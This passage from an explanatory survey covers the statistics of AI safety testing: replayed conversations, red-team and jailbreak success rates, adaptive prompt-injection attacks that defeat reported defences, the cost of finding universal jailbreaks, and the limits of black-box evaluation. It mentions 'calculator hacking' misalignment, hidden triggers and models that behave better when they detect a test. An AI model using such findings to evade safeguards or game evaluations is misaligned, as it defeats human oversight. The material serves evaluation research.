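Replaying conversations can also reveal kinds of failure that nobody was looking for. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of the simulated replies would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. After GPT-5.4's release, they searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misalignment. They calculate that any new kind occurs in at most about 1 in 35,000 replies, assuming the search never misses a kind that appears at least ten times.

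In its announcement, OpenAI says its experiments can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample risky conversations and reweight the results. This wouldn't help with failures that old conversations can't trigger, such as those that depend on a new tool, so they recommend other kinds of testing for rare and severe risks. They give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including.

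## Attackers and red teams who choose prompts to cause failure

A red team, which tries to make a model fail, usually can't reweight its results as importance sampling does. The meaning of its success rate depends on how it chooses its prompts.

### Fixed attacks, adaptive red teams and free attackers

Some tests draw attack prompts at random from a fixed source, such as a public collection. The raw attack success rate then estimates the failure rate on that source, with an ordinary binomial interval. Smoothing and partial pooling work as they do for harmless prompts, because the mathematics doesn't depend on whether prompts are hostile. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) offers a statistical guarantee of this kind for the error rate of a model judge. The prompts may be adversarial, but the guarantee no longer holds if their distribution or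 the model that writes the answers changes.

A red team usually changes its prompts after each result, so its attempts are not draws from one distribution. Suppose a team fails 90 times, discovers what works, and succeeds on every later attempt. Its raw success rate is 1.1% if it stops at the first success, 10% if it stops after 100 attempts, and 91% if it stops after 1,000, although the model and the discovery are the same in each case. Laplace smoothing changes the 10% to 10.8%, which is still a poor forecast of the next attempt because smoothing also ignores the order of the results.

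Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 prompts. Repeating the trial means starting again with a different expert or random seed and no shared information. The share of campaigns that succeed is a meaningful rate that a tester can smooth, but few developers can afford more than a handful of campaigns.

An attacker who can send any prompt can choose the one most likely to cause a failure. The relevant measure is therefore the highest failure probability among those prompts, not an average over a distribution of them. Apart from sampling noise, the measured failure rate for any single prompt is a lower bound on this maximum. A fitted estimate can cover untested prompts only by assuming how they relate to the tested ones.

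Attacks adapted to a defence can succeed far more often than fixed ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in material an AI system reads). Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two of the defences, the attack success rate was as low as 1% under a benchmark's fixed attacks and above 95% under an adaptive search. Better error bars on the fixed test would not have revealed this gap. For example, if 1 in 100 fixed attacks succeeds, the upper limit of the Wilson interval is 5.4%.

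Adaptive attacks can also change which defence looks best. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), fixed attacks on one web agent succeeded 15.9% of the time against a defence called SnapGuard and 70.4% against another called DeAction. Adaptive attacks raised these rates to 80.6% and 74.1%, so DeAction then had the lower rate. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports smaller increases than SnapGuard's. It averaged the success rate of the most successful attack against each defence. With adaptive attacks, this average rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on one small model and by 11.5 percentage points on another.

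### What a single failure proves

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that behavioural testing in general cannot rule out a failure, however many tests a model passes. But one reproduced failure is strong evidence that a model can fail. Kaur expresses this as a likelihood ratio. If a red team would report a reproduced failure by mistake with probability ε, the report multiplies the odds that the model can produce the failing answer by up to 1/ε. If ε is 1%, one report can raise the probability that the model can produce that answer from 1% to about 50%.

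Averaging over prompts can hide one that usually causes failure. Suppose a red team sends 1,000 different prompts once each and one succeeds, for a raw success rate of 0.1%. The team then sends the successful prompt 20 more times and gets 18 harmful answers. The true failure rate for that prompt is probably between 70% and 97%, by the Wilson interval. If the team smooths those 20 results with a prior that has a mean of 0.1% and the weight of 1,000 trials, the estimate is 1.9%. That prior might be reasonable for a prompt picked at random, but the team picked this one because it worked, as an attacker would.

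Some smoothing is justified before the retest. If all 1,000 prompts had a 0.1% chance of causing a failure and the team tried each prompt once, it would still see one failure on average, and the raw failure rate for that prompt would be 100%. The team needs the retest to tell whether the failure was luck.

### Two models that no test can tell apart

Suppose one model always refuses every prompt, and another does the same except on one prompt, where it always complies. A tester who does not try that prompt will get the same results from both models, although the highest failure probability on any prompt is zero for the first and 100% for the second. Any estimate of that probability calculated from the results, whether raw or fitted, will be the same for both models, so it must be wrong by at least 50 percentage points for one of them.

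An adaptive red team has the same problem because it also leaves prompts untried, and more data from the prompts it did try would not help. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to software testing, which gives no information about parts of a program that the tests never run.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, extends the argument from the worst prompt to the average failure rate in deployment. The two models now differ on a set of prompts that makes up a share ε of the test distribution and a larger share δ of the deployment distribution. After m random test prompts, the expected error of any estimate, for at least one of the models, is no less than

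(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

where L is the difference between the models' failure rates on those prompts. If the set makes up one test prompt in 100,000 and one deployment prompt in ten, and L is 1, the error after 10,000 test prompts is at least 2.3 percentage points.

Srivastava also considers a tester who adapts each prompt to the earlier answers. If the dangerous set is a randomly placed fraction ε of all prompts and the model's other answers give no clue to its location, m attempts find it with probability at most mε. If one prompt in a million is dangerous, 10,000 attempts have at most a 1% chance. An outside attacker would have the same difficulty. In this construction, the dangerous prompts can be much more common in deployment than in testing only if someone knows where they are, such as a person who planted a hidden trigger in the model. The success of adaptive attacks suggests that ordinary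 weaknesses are easier to find than randomly placed ones, which helps both red teams and attackers.

### What an assumption about nearby prompts would need to say

To bound the worst case from a finite test, a tester has to assume that similar prompts have similar failure probabilities. A precise version needs a distance d between prompts and a constant K such that, for any two prompts x and y,

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ K × d(x, y)

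where p(x) is the failure probability of prompt x. If every prompt an attacker can send is within distance r of a tested one, the highest failure probability is at most the highest among the tested prompts plus K × r. With a highest tested probability of 1% and K × r equal to 5%, the bound is 6%.

Each part of this is hard to establish for a language model. No known distance between prompts reliably predicts which ones a model will treat alike, and Nasr and colleagues note that small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably. Angell and colleagues' results on reworded requests support this. K would therefore have to be large, which makes the bound useless unless r is tiny.

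A small r requires a huge number of test prompts. If prompts varied along only ten dimensions and the tester divided each into ten steps, covering every combination would take ten billion prompts. Llewellyn and colleagues avoid this by clustering prompts, but an attacker would look for prompts that behave differently from the rest of their cluster.

Researchers can sometimes prove a bound for a smaller component of an AI system. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) studies guardrail classifiers, which screen prompts for harmful requests, and calculates guarantees over whole regions of inputs instead of individual prompts. At the classifiers' best thresholds, the guarantees covered 90% of a modelled distribution of harmful inputs for a classifier based on GPT-2, 80% for one based on Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for one based on BERT. A more cautious threshold raised coverage to 98% for the GPT-2 classifier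 and 100% for the BERT classifier. The method also identified regions where a classifier fails without anyone writing an attack. But the guarantees depend on how well the modelled regions match real harmful requests, and an attacker could choose requests that fall outside those regions.

### The limits on practical attackers

One reply to the untested-prompt argument is that real attackers can't search every prompt either. If a working attack takes more time or money to find than anyone would spend, it may not matter much that it exists. Testers can then measure how much time or money an attack takes instead of a success rate.

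The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system they tested was still vulnerable. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

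FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimates the cost of finding a jailbreak in dollars. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reports finding no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Costs for the four models it tested differed by a factor of more than 100. A developer could use such estimates to compare safeguards that all fail eventually, since their worst-case success rates would all be 100%.

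A failed search gives only a limited guarantee. If five independent campaigns with the same budget all fail, the 95% upper bound on the share of such campaigns that would succeed is 45%. With even a 1% chance of success per campaign, at least one of 1,000 independent attackers would almost certainly succeed and could then share the prompt. The 45% bound also applies only to attackers with similar skill and resources. Nasr and colleagues prefer the usual standard in computer security, which assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. By that standard, a defence that can be broken with a day of computing on ordinary hardware is not secure.

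### Bounds for an attacker with limited influence

Sometimes an attacker, or a change in the user population, can make certain prompts more common but can't choose them freely. The failure rate on the test distribution, p, may then limit the rate after the shift. If no prompt can become more than G times likelier, the new failure rate is at most

min(1, Gp)

The failing prompts together made up a share p of the original distribution, and each prompt's share can grow by at most a factor of G, so the shifted failure rate is at most G times p. If the test shows only that p is below 1% and G is 100, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative. A test on AdvBench with no failures, which bounds p at 0.57%, would give a bound of 57%. To keep the shifted rate below 1% when G is 100, p has to be below 0.01%, and showing that takes about 30,000 prompts without a failure.

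The bound can be much too pessimistic when failures are spread over many prompts. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) study the worst average performance on any subgroup that makes up at least a given share of the data. When that share is 1/G, the problem is the same as this one, and the answer is the average failure probability among the riskiest 1/G of prompts. Suppose a tenth of prompts each fail 10% of the time and the rest never fail. The overall rate is 1%, and with G at 100 the worst possible rate is 10%, while the bound is 100%.

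A fitted model helps because single pass-or-fail results don't show how failures are spread. Li and colleagues train a model to predict losses from chosen attributes of each input, average the predictions for the worst subgroup, and correct for errors in the fit. The result covers only shifts in those attributes. If harmless and dangerous prompts match on them, an attacker can send more of the dangerous ones without changing the attributes the model uses.

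A value for G is hard to justify for an attacker. An attacker who always sends a prompt that appears once in a billion draws from the test distribution has a G of one billion.

Relative entropy is another common measure of how far a distribution has moved. It is the average, over the new distribution, of the logarithm of how much likelier each prompt has become, and its unit with natural logarithms is the nat. The smallest shift that raises a failure rate from p to q is

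q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

The table applies this to an original failure rate of 1 in 10,000, assuming that some prompts always fail and the others never do.

| New failure rate | Smallest shift | Increase in the probability of failing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.036 nats | 100 times |
| 10% | 0.60 nats | 1,000 times |
| 50% | 3.9 nats | 5,000 times |
| 100% | 9.2 nats | 10,000 times |

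The last row illustrates a general result in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018). The paper's upper bound on the new probability is 100% once the relative entropy exceeds −ln p.

A shift of 3.9 nats can occur without an attacker. If users asked only about one subject that made up 2% of the test prompts, in the same proportions as before, the relative entropy would also be 3.9 nats. No prompt would become more than 50 times likelier, so the failure rate could rise to at most 0.5%. An attacker who concentrated the same total shift on the failing prompts could raise it to 50%. Relative entropy can be the same in both cases because it is an average. Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, explain that bounds on rare events require controlling the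 whole distribution of likelihood ratios (new probability divided by old), which here include those of the few prompts whose probability rises most.

### When a failed attack is evidence of safety

Kaur's limits on what a clean benchmark can show are less severe for active red teaming, because a skilled team can make failures common. The evidence depends on two probabilities: q₁, the chance that a campaign succeeds against a model with an elevated risk, and q₀, the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If n independent campaigns all fail, the likelihood ratio is

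Λ₀ = [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ

If a red-team campaign has a 90% chance of finding a failure when the model's risk is elevated (q₁ = 0.9) and a 10% chance when it isn't (q₀ = 0.1), a campaign that finds none gives a likelihood ratio of 1/9, or 3.17 bits of evidence against elevated risk. A tester who had given elevated risk a 50% chance would lower that to 10%. If the failure rates per prompt were 0.1% with elevated risk and 0.05% without it, a benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to provide as much evidence.

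If q₀ is 0.85 instead, the campaign succeeds against nearly every model, and one failed campaign gives a ratio of only 2/3. Five failed campaigns provide 2.92 bits, still less than the single campaign above. If both probabilities are 0.9, a failed campaign provides no evidence. An attack is therefore a good test of safety only if it succeeds more often on unsafe models than on acceptable ones, however high its overall success rate.

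Including the chance of each result makes the comparison even more lopsided. An acceptable model has a 90% chance of resisting the campaign with q₀ at 0.1, but only about a 1 in 13,000 chance of resisting all five campaigns with q₀ at 0.85, so a developer would almost never obtain that evidence.

Both probabilities are hard to measure. Kaur recommends estimating q₁ on a reference model that testers know to be capable of the harmful behaviour. Nine successes in ten campaigns would give an estimate of 0.9, but the Wilson interval runs from 0.60 to 0.98. With q₁ at 0.6 and q₀ at 0.1, a failed campaign lowers the probability of the elevated risk only from 50% to 31%. Estimating q₀ requires campaigns against an acceptable model, and it is harder to establish that a model is acceptable than that it is capable of the harmful behaviour. Testers who know only an upper limit on q₀ can use it to get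 a cautious estimate of the evidence. The calculation overstates the evidence if the tested model detects the test and behaves better than the reference model did.

### Comparing attack success rates

Researchers often use attack success rates to claim that one model is safer than another, or that one attack is stronger. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many such claims lack support. They consider a comparison meaningful if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and measure those quantities accurately. To define the quantity, testers should state what counts as success, which distribution of harmful goals they care about, what the attacker can do, and how they combine several attempts at one goal into a single result.

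Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack had 392 attempts at each request, while the older one had a single final answer. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time, so the reported gap doesn't show which attack works better with equal attempts. In their own experiment, sending each request to Llama 2 7B 50 times with no attack succeeded on 83% of requests at one sampling setting. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier comparison scored 88% with about 50 attempts, although that comparison used a different judge.

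Even when the goals and attempts match, a judge's errors can make equally safe models appear to differ. Suppose two models both fail on 50% of prompts, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If it catches 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its passes, that model's measured failure rate is 46%. If it catches 90% of the second model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its passes, the measured rate is 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack.

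The prompts can also be poor examples of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, was borderline in seven, and was clearly allowed in two. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence about safety.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three models, using 50 requests from AdvBench. One type of attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but in only 2.7% when a language model judged the content, which moved it from first to last in the ranking. On one model, many of the supposed successes only translated the request without answering it.

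Nguyen and colleagues also changed both the number of attempts and the structure of the search for two attacks on one model. The attack that had led by 32 percentage points then trailed by 50. Because they made both changes together, the experiment doesn't show which caused the reversal. In another test, no plain requests to Llama 2 succeeded with one attempt each, according to the model judge, but 50% succeeded when the researchers allowed 100 attempts.

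Fitted estimates can fix some of these comparisons. If testers publish the number of successes and attempts for each request, a Beta model can estimate both attacks' success rates at the same number of attempts. Human labels for a sample of each model's answers can correct for unequal judge errors. A published percentage alone is not enough for either calculation, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often leave unclear how the percentage was calculated.
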